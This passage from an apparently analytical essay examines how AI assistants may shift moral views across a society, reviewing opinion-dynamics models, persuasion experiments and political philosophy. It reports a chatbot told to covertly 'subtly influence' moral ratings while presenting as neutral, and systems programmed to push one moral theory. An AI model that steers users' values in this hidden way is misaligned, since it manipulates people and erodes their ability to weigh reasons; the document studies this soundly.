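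Acemoglu and colleagues also find that fast retraining is risky, whereas in the earlier formula faster learning left people with more influence. The results differ because the assumptions do. The formula counts people equally and assumes the assistant starts with a view that is better diluted. In their model, the assistant starts with no view but can pick up and strengthen an already unequal pattern of influence. When retraining is fast enough, almost no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of societies they consider. They also find that several local sources, each trained on the people who know about its topic, improve learning compared with having none. Replacing these with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic.

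In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model what happens when people don't realise that their own views are coming back to them. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person keeps making fresh observations of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence although their earlier beliefs are part of it, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns their updated beliefs, and its next announcement sounds more confident.

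In a group of N members, counting one AI, let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, new observations outweigh the beliefs that people and the AI repeat to each other, and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the effect of this repetition grows faster than the evidence, and the group settles, with certainty, on something false. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough to cause this. The formula implies that ten million people would need far less trust, but Qiu and colleagues caution against applying it this way because people tend to trust each voice less as a group gets bigger.

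They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about human beings, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and because language models have tendencies that people may not share. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that the final beliefs of groups of language models depended surprisingly little on their initial beliefs, contrary to what the DeGroot model predicts.

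The real-world part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses about 740,000 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those to do with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. The results are mixed:

- Over the year, variety in these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo.
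- On the main measure, the trend in variety bent downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six ways of running the analysis linked version changes to less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say that they don't know why the drops occurred. The concepts in people's messages are also an imperfect guide to their moral beliefs. Someone can stop asking about abortion and start asking about tax without changing her mind about either. And people's priorities can shift in one direction without becoming detectably more alike, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

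*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument about culture, treating beliefs and practices as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed people to carry it. Many spread because they helped the people who held them, and those that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear when the communities failed. This feedback was a weak safeguard, since plenty of cruel practices lasted for centuries, but it limited how bad things could get. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on much of a culture, a variant could thrive because it suits those systems, regardless of its effect on people. Change could also come too fast for people to learn from it.

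The argument would apply to care for the old. When a society stops looking after its old people, the middle-aged eventually see what happened to their parents and fear the same for themselves. Their experience works against the new norm. But if most of what people read about the subject comes from assistants, and developers train the next assistants on text that the last ones wrote, the assistants can keep repeating the norm while that experience barely affects their answers.

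As evidence that patterns can spread through training text, Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about it, the stories entered later training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. They accept that the actual harm was small. The case is very different from a culture that no longer responds to human welfare. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The care example doesn't need that assumption, but it supports a much smaller conclusion, because people in it still write, argue and raise their children. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list education and open criticism among the ways people deliberately steer their culture.

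### Fading, resistance and rivals

The DeGroot model exaggerates the cumulative effect because it assumes that a shifted view stays put until something else moves it, whereas real shifts fade. Suppose a woman consults the assistant once a year and each conversation lowers her number by half a point. If a tenth of any shift survives until the next conversation, the total never exceeds about 0.56 points. If nine-tenths survive, it climbs toward 5. The experiments mentioned earlier differ on how long shifts last, since one shift had almost gone by the next task and another was still there after 14 days. Fading also protects a society's average better than it protects people near the threshold, who may have signed a lease before the shift fades.

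People also resist. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a variant of the DeGroot model, due to the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which everyone keeps returning part of the way to the view they began with. Call the weight on that starting view λ. The AI in their model edits what people write to each other, but its effect is the same as adding an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion to everyone's circle. For a population with equal stubbornness and balanced influence, the final shift in the average is the AI's one-off push multiplied by:

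(1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Here 1 − m is how strongly the AI pulls each message toward its own position. Suppose that in the care example this pull is 2% and the one-off push is half a point. If people put 10% of their weight on their starting view, the average eventually moves by about 3.8 points. At 30% it moves by 1.1 points, and at 50% by slightly less than the original half point. So modest stubbornness is enough to produce a limited shift instead of the complete takeover in the fixed-source model, and strong stubbornness stops the network from amplifying the push at all.

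In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 accounts and 60% of users letting a model edit their posts, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off push under the most favourable settings. Tsirtsis and colleagues can cite experiments with human subjects in support of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but nobody has measured λ for a question like the care of a parent, and the size of the shift varies severalfold with λ.

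Other sources also compete with the assistant for influence. If two sources with different views never change them, the DeGroot model no longer ends in agreement, and everyone else settles somewhere between the two. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) studies such a contest between two media outlets, using CNN and Fox News as the example. Suppose the churches in the care example hold steady at 75 while the assistant stays at 25. If people give each of them 2% of their attention, the average stays at 50. If the churches get 6% and the assistant still gets 2%, the average rises to 62.5. An observer might conclude that the assistant had no influence, although without it the average would have risen to 75. People who hear few other voices are probably easier to influence. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proposes, based on simulations,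 that AI shifts opinion more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed ones.

Cancellation of this kind does not make a process legitimate. If the churches and the company both used invented statistics to push people in opposite directions, the average could stay at 50 for decades while millions of people made decisions based on false information.

A large sum can also be legitimate. Suppose a government introduces six months of paid leave for anyone caring for a parent, and the assistant mentions it in every answer. The average weight on family duty rises by 5 points, ten times the lean. The shift is all in one direction and comes through one company's product, and with the earlier threshold it would change nearly a million decisions a year. Few people would object, because the leave exists, it bears on the choice, and anyone can look it up.

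Concentrated influence isn't necessarily a fault, either. During an epidemic, most of a country may sensibly base its view of a vaccine on one agency's trials. The agency publishes its data, so other scientists can find the mistakes. In the care example, however, nobody has published the emphasis, and the company may not know it exists. This also makes it hard to say who should answer for the 100,000 decisions.

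## Experiments on conversations that change moral judgements

Several experiments have measured how much real conversations with AI systems change people's moral views. The one by Rahman and colleagues is closest to the care example, because the researchers told the models not to push anyone in any direction.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Each of the 200 participants completed three phases in one session of about half an hour. In each phase, they read a real dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, wrote advice for that person, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about the better-paid job in another city. Another was about an 18-year-old who wants to be a personal trainer but whose stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from his family, though he pays half their rent and does most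 of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

Participants worked without AI in the first phase, which served as a baseline. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, before writing their advice. The models' instructions ruled out recommendations and named no values. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth considering. People could then type whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which combined the three models' restatements of considerations already in the dilemma. In the third phase, everyone faced a new dilemma without AI.

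The questionnaire was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people who care about different things and asks how much each of them resembles the reader, from 1 to 6. The researchers split its 57 portraits into three sets, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. They also subtracted each person's average rating from her scores, since someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything. That left four scores: openness to change (O), self-enhancement, meaning ambition and power (E), conservation, meaning tradition and security (C), and self-transcendence, meaning concern for others (T). The main outcome combines them:

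personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

A score above zero means that personal interests outweigh social ties. All four groups started slightly below zero, and the three that talked to a model were above it afterwards. Relative to the change among the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The effect sizes (d) are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, measured in standard deviations of people's starting scores. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. Relative to the differences between people, the shifts are also 15 to 20 times as large as the lean in the care example.

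Self-enhancement accounted for the shift. Participants placed more importance on their own success, while their ratings of concern for others, before the subtraction, hardly dropped. This is the kind of change the care example describes.

By the third phase, the difference between talkers and readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the talkers moving back. The rest came from the readers, whose personal focus rose gradually through all three phases. Perhaps working through several such dilemmas raises personal focus even without a conversation, and the conversation only sped up the rise. With 50 people in each group, the experiment also could not have detected a remaining shift as small as the care example's lean.

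Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward personal interests, because audits of commercial models keep finding the values typical of rich Western countries. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* also describes a lean that appeared without instructions. People who read a chatbot's default summaries averaged 3.57 on a scale of political opinion, slightly more liberal than the 3.47 average of people who read Wikipedia's.

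But Rahman and colleagues compared talking with reading, rather than a leaning assistant with a balanced one. The talkers spent about four minutes longer on the second phase and had to put their own thoughts into words. If ten minutes of talking with another person would have moved them as far, the shift may have little to do with the models' values. The close agreement between three companies' models fits either explanation, since the models might share a lean or might all simply have got people talking. A shift that comes from thinking longer about a problem also looks much more legitimate than one that comes from a hidden emphasis. A second comparison group, which discussed the dilemma with another person for the same length of time, would have helped to distinguish the effect of the models' values from the effect of talking.

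### Systems told to push a moral view

In the other two experiments, the researchers told the systems which way to push people's judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, of whom 47 answered again after about two weeks. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating an act, they chatted for five minutes with a system built on ByteDance's Doubao model and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot argued about the act, trying to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the four control rounds, it made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

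Among the 26 people who had given low ratings to begin with, ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Across all 47 people, ratings that it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Average ratings in the small-talk rounds did not change.

The paper gives immediate effect sizes of 1.58 for stricter judgements and 0.74 for more lenient ones. Dividing the average changes by the spread of ratings between people gives about 0.95 and 0.45, so the average changes in scale points are probably a safer guide to the size of the effects. The paper describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant.

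Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, which is also where the chatbot was pushing, so drift could be mistaken for persuasion. Ratings in the small-talk rounds did not drift within the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But high ratings in those rounds did fall over the following two weeks. Some of the gap between the acts people had argued about and the acts they had not may therefore have closed by then.

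In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one of two sets of principles. The deontological version judged acts by whether they broke moral rules, and the utilitarian version by whether they produced the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

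In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, while in the rest a similar act does too little good to justify the harm. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves seems to be following a rule, while someone who accepts it only when it does enough good to justify it seems to be weighing consequences. The researchers used the pattern of answers to calculate a separate score for each inclination.

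Both scores moved toward the principles of the system people had talked to. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the consequence-based score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Relative to each group's starting score, about 70% of the rise in rule-based inclination and about 80% of the rise in consequence-based inclination remained.

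Unlike the first experiment, the second included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Among 274 Americans, the deontological system raised rule-based inclination by 0.77 standard deviations compared with that group, and the utilitarian system raised consequence-based inclination by 0.67.

The participants in the second experiment also gave their opinions on 11 new public policies that the system had not been set up to argue about. Increases in rule-based inclination were associated with less willingness to vote for each of them, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on not breaking moral rules become wary of endorsing any change. The utilitarian system had no detectable effect of this kind. The policy results estimate the system's effect on votes indirectly, through its effect on moral inclination. They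 are weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups' votes, because they would also reflect any existing tendency of people with strong moral rules to oppose such policies.

### Why some shifts lasted

Deliberate persuasion may last while unintended influence fades. Rahman and colleagues explain their result by saying that recently activated ideas affect a judgement only temporarily, whereas a person can retain a good argument.

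The experiments also measured different things. In both studies of deliberate persuasion, the researchers asked participants about the same cases again two weeks later. A participant who had decided that the teacher with the ruler did nothing terrible could simply remember that decision. Rahman and colleagues used a harder test, asking about general priorities after a fresh dilemma. In the Hong Kong experiment, the effect did not reliably spread even to the related question of how severely the person should be punished. Lyu and colleagues' policy results suggest a wider effect, but they collected those opinions in the same session as the conversations.

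Changes in general values can outlast a single task. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later. Unlike theirs, that exercise was meant to change values. Nobody has compared a directive and a non-directive assistant using the same questions and the same delay, so it is still unknown how much of the difference in persistence comes from the persuasion.

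### Moving, moving together and becoming alike

Suppose three people score 30, 50 and 70 for the weight they give to family duty. If their scores become 25, 45 and 65, all three have dropped by 5 points and are no more alike than before. If the scores become 40, 50 and 60, the three are more alike and their average has not changed. If they become 20, 50 and 80, two people have moved 10 points each and the group is more divided, but the average is still 50. News about AI and values tends to treat these changes as the same thing, but an experiment can find any one of them without the others.

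In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending while talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The framing changed the budgets people chose, but some participants whose own values clashed with it held their original preference more firmly.

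Rahman and colleagues found common movement. To check for convergence, they measured how far each person's set of four scores lay from their group's average. These distances had not shrunk detectably straight after the conversations, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a reduction of less than about a quarter of the original spread.

In the third phase, after the common shift had disappeared, the talkers' profiles were less spread out than the readers' by about 27% of the starting spread. Roughly half of that gap came from the readers' profiles spreading out. The researchers then separated which values people put first from how strongly they prioritised them. Only the differences in strength had narrowed, and people still ranked their values in as many different ways as before.

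The advice participants wrote did not become more alike either. Each person's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. Although people took different things from their conversations, their judgements still shifted in one direction on average.

The Hong Kong chatbot pulled participants' ratings toward the middle of the scale. Among the 26 people who judged some acts harshly and others mildly, the gap between the two kinds of rating fell from 4.3 points to 2.7. An assistant that had this effect across a whole country could bring people's judgements closer together while hardly moving the national average. The researchers did not test whether participants' judgements became more alike.

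Lyu and colleagues did not test whether opinions converged, but the standard deviations they report show no clear narrowing. In the group that talked to the utilitarian system, opinions were more spread out afterwards than before. The two groups also moved apart, so a society split between two such assistants might become more polarised even if neither assistant mentioned politics.

### Which conversations would pass

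The conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would pass nearly every test of manipulation. The models had no side to promote and no penalty to threaten, and the decision stayed with the participant. A rater using the rubric in *Who's in Charge?* would probably score most of the conversations "none". The average effect was plain, but only in comparison with people who had not had the conversation, so a test based on effects could not show that any one participant would have ranked ambition lower if she had read the fixed text.

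The Hong Kong chatbot fails on intent and on openness, because its instructions described it as neutral, told it to "subtly influence" the ratings, and forbade it to reveal the direction. It also fails Gorin's test of whether the influence tracks reasons. It chose which way to push based on the participant's rating, so two people who disagreed about the same manager would have heard opposite arguments. Yet the instructions also called for politeness, open questions and frankness about uncertainty, so an assessor who saw only a transcript might have taken the chatbot for a good ethics tutor.

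Lyu and colleagues' systems are harder to classify. A friend who always argues like a Kantian is not manipulating anyone, at least if people know that about her. A system that consistently reasons from one moral theory might pass most tests if its users knew which theory it was and if it did not omit considerations against its conclusions. Users who don't know which theory it uses are in much the same position as Breakey's Bob.

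This gives some support to judging conversations one at a time. In the clearest case of a failed test, researchers found effects two weeks later. After the conversations that passed, the average shift had faded by the next task, and the only detectable difference was a narrower spread in how strongly people ranked their values. But the conversations that passed were the ones that moved people in a common direction across three companies' products, without anyone intending it.

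Testing for hidden influence requires knowing what people noticed, but none of the three experiments measured this directly. The Hong Kong researchers infer that participants were unaware because they rated the persuasive chatbot as no less likeable, and no more convincing, than the one that made small talk. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Rahman and colleagues asked participants about qualities such as the models' intelligence and trustworthiness, but not whether they felt steered. These impressions did not predict whose judgements shifted. Lyu and colleagues report no measure of awareness among their main results. Better evidence comes from a study of biased writing assistants, cited by Rahman and colleagues, in which most participants did not notice the influence and warning them did not reduce it.

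However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when the system justified it badly. The reasons therefore had some effect on whether participants adopted the advice, which counts in favour of the resulting views. But this sensitivity to bad reasons would not protect anyone in the care example, where both sides get good reasons and one side gets slightly more of them.

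### Repeated use

Each participant in these experiments had one session. The "repeated interactions" that Lyu and colleagues describe were 20 dilemmas in a row. Two of the three studies used paid participants recruited online, and in all three the problems were invented or belonged to other people. Someone whose own father is ill might resist an assistant's emphasis more, because she knows the situation, or less, because she is frightened and talks to the assistant every night. The outcomes were also answers to questions, and none of the researchers followed up to see whether anyone took a job or looked after a relative.

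Longer experiments have mostly measured outcomes other than moral judgement. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review controlled trials lasting three to twelve weeks, with outcomes including loneliness, intimacy, dependence on AI and relationships with other people. They recommend using existing value questionnaires to track slower changes in people's perspectives, and warn that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

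Other large trials have similar gaps:

- Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Feelings of closeness, and opinions of how competent and useful the model was, changed mainly with repeated exposure, and depended less on whether it knew anything about the person.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults, most of whom had 12 advice sessions over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral system. It tracked their social lives and their preference for AI over human advice.
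- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had about 1,000 people talk to a model about politics every day for four weeks, and compared their mood, well-being and loneliness before and after.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. If the same holds for moral advice, people will consult the assistant more often over time, and any slant in its advice will have more influence on them overall, even if the effect of each conversation does not grow.

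A trial of repeated use could randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant, one with the opposite emphasis, or none, and give them a value questionnaire every month for a year. It would show whether small shifts build up, fade each time, or shrink as people get used to the assistant. It would still reveal little about a whole society, because participants would talk to each other and to everyone else. If people without an assistant have relatives and colleagues who use one, they will pick up some of its emphasis second-hand, so the groups will look more alike and the trial will understate the effect. Randomly assigning whole towns would reduce the problem, but the same few assistants already serve nearly all of them.

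## Whether fair steps guarantee a fair outcome

Suppose a year-long trial found that the effect of the assistant's emphasis does build up, and that people had come to care less about family duty through conversations that each passed every test. Someone who judges conversations one at a time could accept the finding and still see nothing wrong, because on this view any result of acceptable conversations is itself acceptable.

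For fifty years, political philosophers have argued about the same inference applied to money. Robert Nozick defended it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He held that people are entitled to what they own if someone first acquired it fairly and each later owner got it by gift, sale or some other voluntary transfer. If there was theft or fraud along the way, someone has to put it right. On his view, it doesn't matter how much one person has compared with another.

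Nozick's best-known example, about the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks just, perhaps an equal one. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every home ticket, and the fans cheerfully drop the money into a box with his name on it. By the end of the season a million people have come and he has $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. The fans were entitled to their money, which surely included the right to give it to Chamberlain, and the people who stayed at home have as much as before. To restore the old pattern, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

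### The same argument about beliefs

Nozick compared just transfers to valid rules of inference, which never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. On a parallel account of moral change, a society's views are legitimate if its members started from acceptable views and moved to new ones through acceptable persuasion. If an acceptable conversation never turns legitimate views into illegitimate ones, then views that were legitimate at the start remain so after each conversation, however many there are.

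Nozick's point about interference is, if anything, stronger for beliefs. To hold the average weight on family duty at 50 on the 100-point scale, a government would have to keep correcting the conclusions people drew from honest conversations, which is worse than taking back quarters.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise, and the one about starting points is doubtful. Nozick could at least imagine unowned land that somebody was first to farm, but nobody starts without moral beliefs and then acquires some fairly, because children absorb them from their parents before they can assess them. If a society's old view of care took hold because daughters had no say, then even flawless persuasion would have a dubious starting point. Past thefts of land create a similar problem for Nozick, who answered it with a principle of rectification but left the details open.

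Acceptable persuasion also probably doesn't always preserve legitimacy. Deduction preserves truth, but people rarely change their minds about their fathers by deduction. If each step of an argument has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, a thousand-step argument has only about a 37% chance of containing no error. Some conversations also pass tests of acceptability only because a slight emphasis is hard to detect. A defender of the principle could reply that some of those conversations weren't acceptable after all. That would save the principle, but nobody could then apply it by reading transcripts one at a time.

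### How fair agreements can undermine fairness

John Rawls argues in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978) that principles of justice apply first to a society's basic structure. This is the way its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, fit together and assign rights, duties and advantages. One of his reasons is that many separate agreements, each apparently fair and made without breaking any rules, can gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair.

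In a hypothetical valley, every family owns a farm. Some families have bad harvests, some have no children and some want to live in the city, and over sixty years they sell, one after another, to the same neighbour at a fair price. Nobody lies or threatens anyone. The neighbour's grandchildren end up owning the whole valley, and a young man who wants to work there has to take whatever wage they offer. His grandfather signed the same sort of contract but could have worked at the farm next door instead.

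No sensible rule about individual sales would have prevented this. A seller can check that the price is fair and the buyer honest, but she can't predict who will own the valley in sixty years, and her own sale hardly affects that. Rawls concludes that a society needs a division of labour between two sets of rules. Contract law and the ban on fraud apply directly to what people do, and have to be simple enough to follow. Inheritance laws, taxes and public education keep the surrounding conditions fair from one generation to the next, which Rawls calls preserving background justice. With both in place, people can pursue their own aims without working out how each purchase affects society.

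Rawls's illustration also comes from basketball. In the draft, last season's worst teams choose first among the new players and the champions choose last, which keeps the teams evenly matched enough for a decent game. The draft doesn't decide who wins, and no official takes points off the leading team at half-time. Rawls answers Nozick's complaint about interference in a similar way, arguing that people know about taxes in advance and can plan around them, so collecting them doesn't mean meddling in each transaction. Once fair background rules are in force, Rawls accepts whatever distribution people's choices produce, so on this point he is closer to Nozick than he first appears.

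A follower of Nozick could still argue that the young man's contract is no less free than his grandfather's. Nozick imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who rank one another in the same order. The most popular pair marry, then the next pair, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick argued that these two still choose voluntarily, because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so.

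*The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) distinguishes two ways to press Rawls's argument against such a reply. An internal criticism holds that Nozick's own values, free and fair dealing, require a fair background. An external criticism holds that Nozick's idea of freedom and fairness was too thin. The paper reads Rawls as making the external criticism, but reports that others are divided over which he meant.

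The internal criticism seems stronger when applied to belief. Nozick can keep his position on the young man because he holds that a transfer needs only the consent of people acting within their rights. People who defend persuasion usually do so because it gives listeners reasons they can weigh. A listener is less able to weigh those reasons if everyone she might consult got their opinion from one source, so the persuasion loses some of what its defenders valued.

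*The Limits of Background Justice* also argues that Rawls's reasoning cannot settle how widely principles of justice apply. His reasoning shows that people who deal with one another need fair conditions, but whether the relevant group is a nation or the whole world has to be decided on other grounds. The same problem arises for the assistant in the care example, which might have users in forty countries. It might be one source of advice among dozens in a country where few people use it and the main source in another. The background argument alone can't settle whether to judge one worldwide process or forty national ones.

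### Sandy's search for a flat

Rawls's argument is about what happens over generations, but an unjust structure can also harm someone within a few months. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two. A developer has bought her building and plans to convert it into condominiums. Sandy doesn't much mind at first, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall.

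A letting agent goes out of his way to help Sandy, but she can't afford the few flats near the mall. The flats she can afford are so far away that she decides to buy a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent her savings on the down payment for the car, so she can't take the flat, and she may become homeless.

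Young thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice, although nobody in the story has mistreated her. Sandy has done nothing wrong, and her situation is not bad luck, because a city that leaves housing to the market will predictably have too few decent flats for people on low wages. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), adds that Sandy lives in an affluent society in which other people benefit from the practices that put her in this position.

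According to Young, the cause is the social structure. It includes rules and routines, the resources that people can draw on, and physical things such as roads and railway lines, whose locations reflect earlier decisions. Together these put people in positions with more or fewer options. The owner of an apartment complex has constraints too, but Sandy has almost no options.

For Young, a structure exists only through what people do, and their beliefs are part of it. Many people move to the suburbs because they think of them as safer and more comfortable than city centres, and the suburbs then get better schools and shops. Some city neighbourhoods lose people and money and become less comfortable, as people expected. Sandy shares the general preference for the suburbs, which has helped to price her out of them. Young uses Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finalities" for results like this,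 which nobody intends but everybody then has to live with.

On this account, justice is primarily about how a society's institutions work together, and whether they protect people from domination and give them the chance to live well by their own standards. It concerns the actions of individuals and the policies of particular institutions "only secondarily", insofar as they help make up the structure. Young would still blame a bank that refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods, or a landlord who lets his building rot. She treats what blameless participants owe as a separate question of responsibility.

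If legitimacy works as justice does for Young, the process comes first, and both the conversation and the developer's policy matter mainly for what they contribute to it. For a case like Sandy's, suppose that, after years of the assistant's advice, most people in a town think it normal to move away from an ailing parent. The day centre closes because it has too few volunteers, and employers stop offering leave that hardly anyone requests. A man who still believes he should stay with his father has to give up his job to do it, even though his neighbours are kind and his manager is sorry.

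He may well suffer a structural injustice, but it doesn't follow that the town's change of mind was illegitimate. In many countries women came to reject the idea that a wife should give up her work to nurse her husband's parents. Some old people lost care as a result, and where nothing replaced it, they had a serious complaint against their society. But few would conclude that the women had changed their minds in an unacceptable way.

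Sandy's case also differs from most moral change because almost everyone can agree that homelessness is bad for her before anyone explains how she got there. In the care example, the older and younger generations disagree about whether it is bad for people to put careers first. A standard for the process therefore can't start by assuming that the new view is bad, the way Young starts by assuming that Sandy's situation is bad.

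### Whether personal choices count

In a 1997 article, "Where the Action Is", G. A. Cohen argued that justice also applies to what individuals choose to do within just institutions. He was criticizing Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Hodgson (2012), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, explains that Rawls applies this principle to institutions, not to personal choices. In Rawls's view, someone who obeys the rules and helps to keep the institutions going has done what justice requires, and needn't choose her job or salary for the sake of the poor.

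Suppose an engineer would happily work full time for £60,000 but tells her employer that she will halve her hours unless she gets £100,000. Her work pays for public services, so the poorest would lose if she cut her hours, and just institutions might therefore allow the higher salary. Cohen objects that the inequality is necessary only because the engineer makes it so, and that she would work for less if she really accepted the difference principle.

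Rawls might reply that the basic structure deserves special treatment because it affects people's lives so deeply. But family customs also affect them deeply, and the law doesn't impose most of these customs. Cohen argued that this creates a dilemma for Rawls. If the basic structure includes only what the law enforces, leaving out these customs is arbitrary. If it includes them too, then it consists partly of people's everyday choices, and those choices are also subject to justice.

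Hodgson's solution is to ask whether something has a "controlling influence" on people's ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Being born into a basic structure is like being born in the middle of a game that one can't leave and whose rules affect most of life. A habit of holding out for higher pay doesn't have that much control in a society that already satisfies the difference principle, but according to Hodgson a sexist ethos does, because it affects how the basic structure works at a deep enough level. So shared attitudes sometimes matter to justice in the way that laws do.

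The assistant's slight emphasis does not look like a controlling influence, because the woman in the care example can still conclude that she should stay, and act on it. Its influence would come closer to control if schools, clinics and employers all relied on the assistant and nobody could deal with them in any other way. But a legitimate process may require more than the absence of control. Cohen's objection suggests that its institutions might also have to provide the benefit they were set up for. A government could pay for a family adviser in every town, but that benefit would be lost if the advisers simply copied out the assistant's answer or people went only to get a form stamped.

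Cohen's objection also makes it harder for the developer to treat fairness as the government's business. If the company's staff found the emphasis and could easily correct it, they might still have a duty to do so even if no law required it. In an influential reply to Cohen, Andrew Williams argued that the demands of justice must be public, meaning that people can tell whether they and others are meeting them. It is hard to know whether an engineer could cheerfully work for less, and just as hard to know whether a friend thought about your problem or repeated what the assistant told her. An outsider can at least audit the assistant, so Williams's reply, if it is right, is a stronger objection to demands on private conversation than to demands on developers.

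### Why beliefs are unlike money

Rawls, Young and Cohen were all concerned with advantages such as money and housing, which differ from beliefs in important ways. A fan who gives Chamberlain 25 cents no longer has the money, but someone who persuades a friend keeps her own belief. A whole society can hold the same view without leaving anyone with less, so beliefs don't have to be divided fairly, and it would be absurd to complain that too many people oppose slavery.

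However, some things that shape belief are scarce. A six-paragraph answer has limited room, and people have only so many evenings to talk a problem over. In the DeGroot model, a person who gives the assistant more weight must give less to her sister or to her own earlier view. Rawls's worry about concentrated wealth therefore applies better to influence than to belief.

The fan can also give Chamberlain money on a whim, but nobody is entitled to believe on a whim that her father will recover, because beliefs should respond to evidence. This is why widespread agreement is often a sign that a belief is true. Most people now accept that smoking causes lung cancer, partly because it is true and researchers could demonstrate it.

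Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs can be true in the same way as factual beliefs. But many of people's reasons for their moral beliefs depend on facts, such as how badly an old man copes alone or whether he wants his daughter to give up her job. Learning such facts counts in favour of a change of view, as it did when the assistant told everyone about paid leave. In the original care example, views could have changed without anyone learning anything new.

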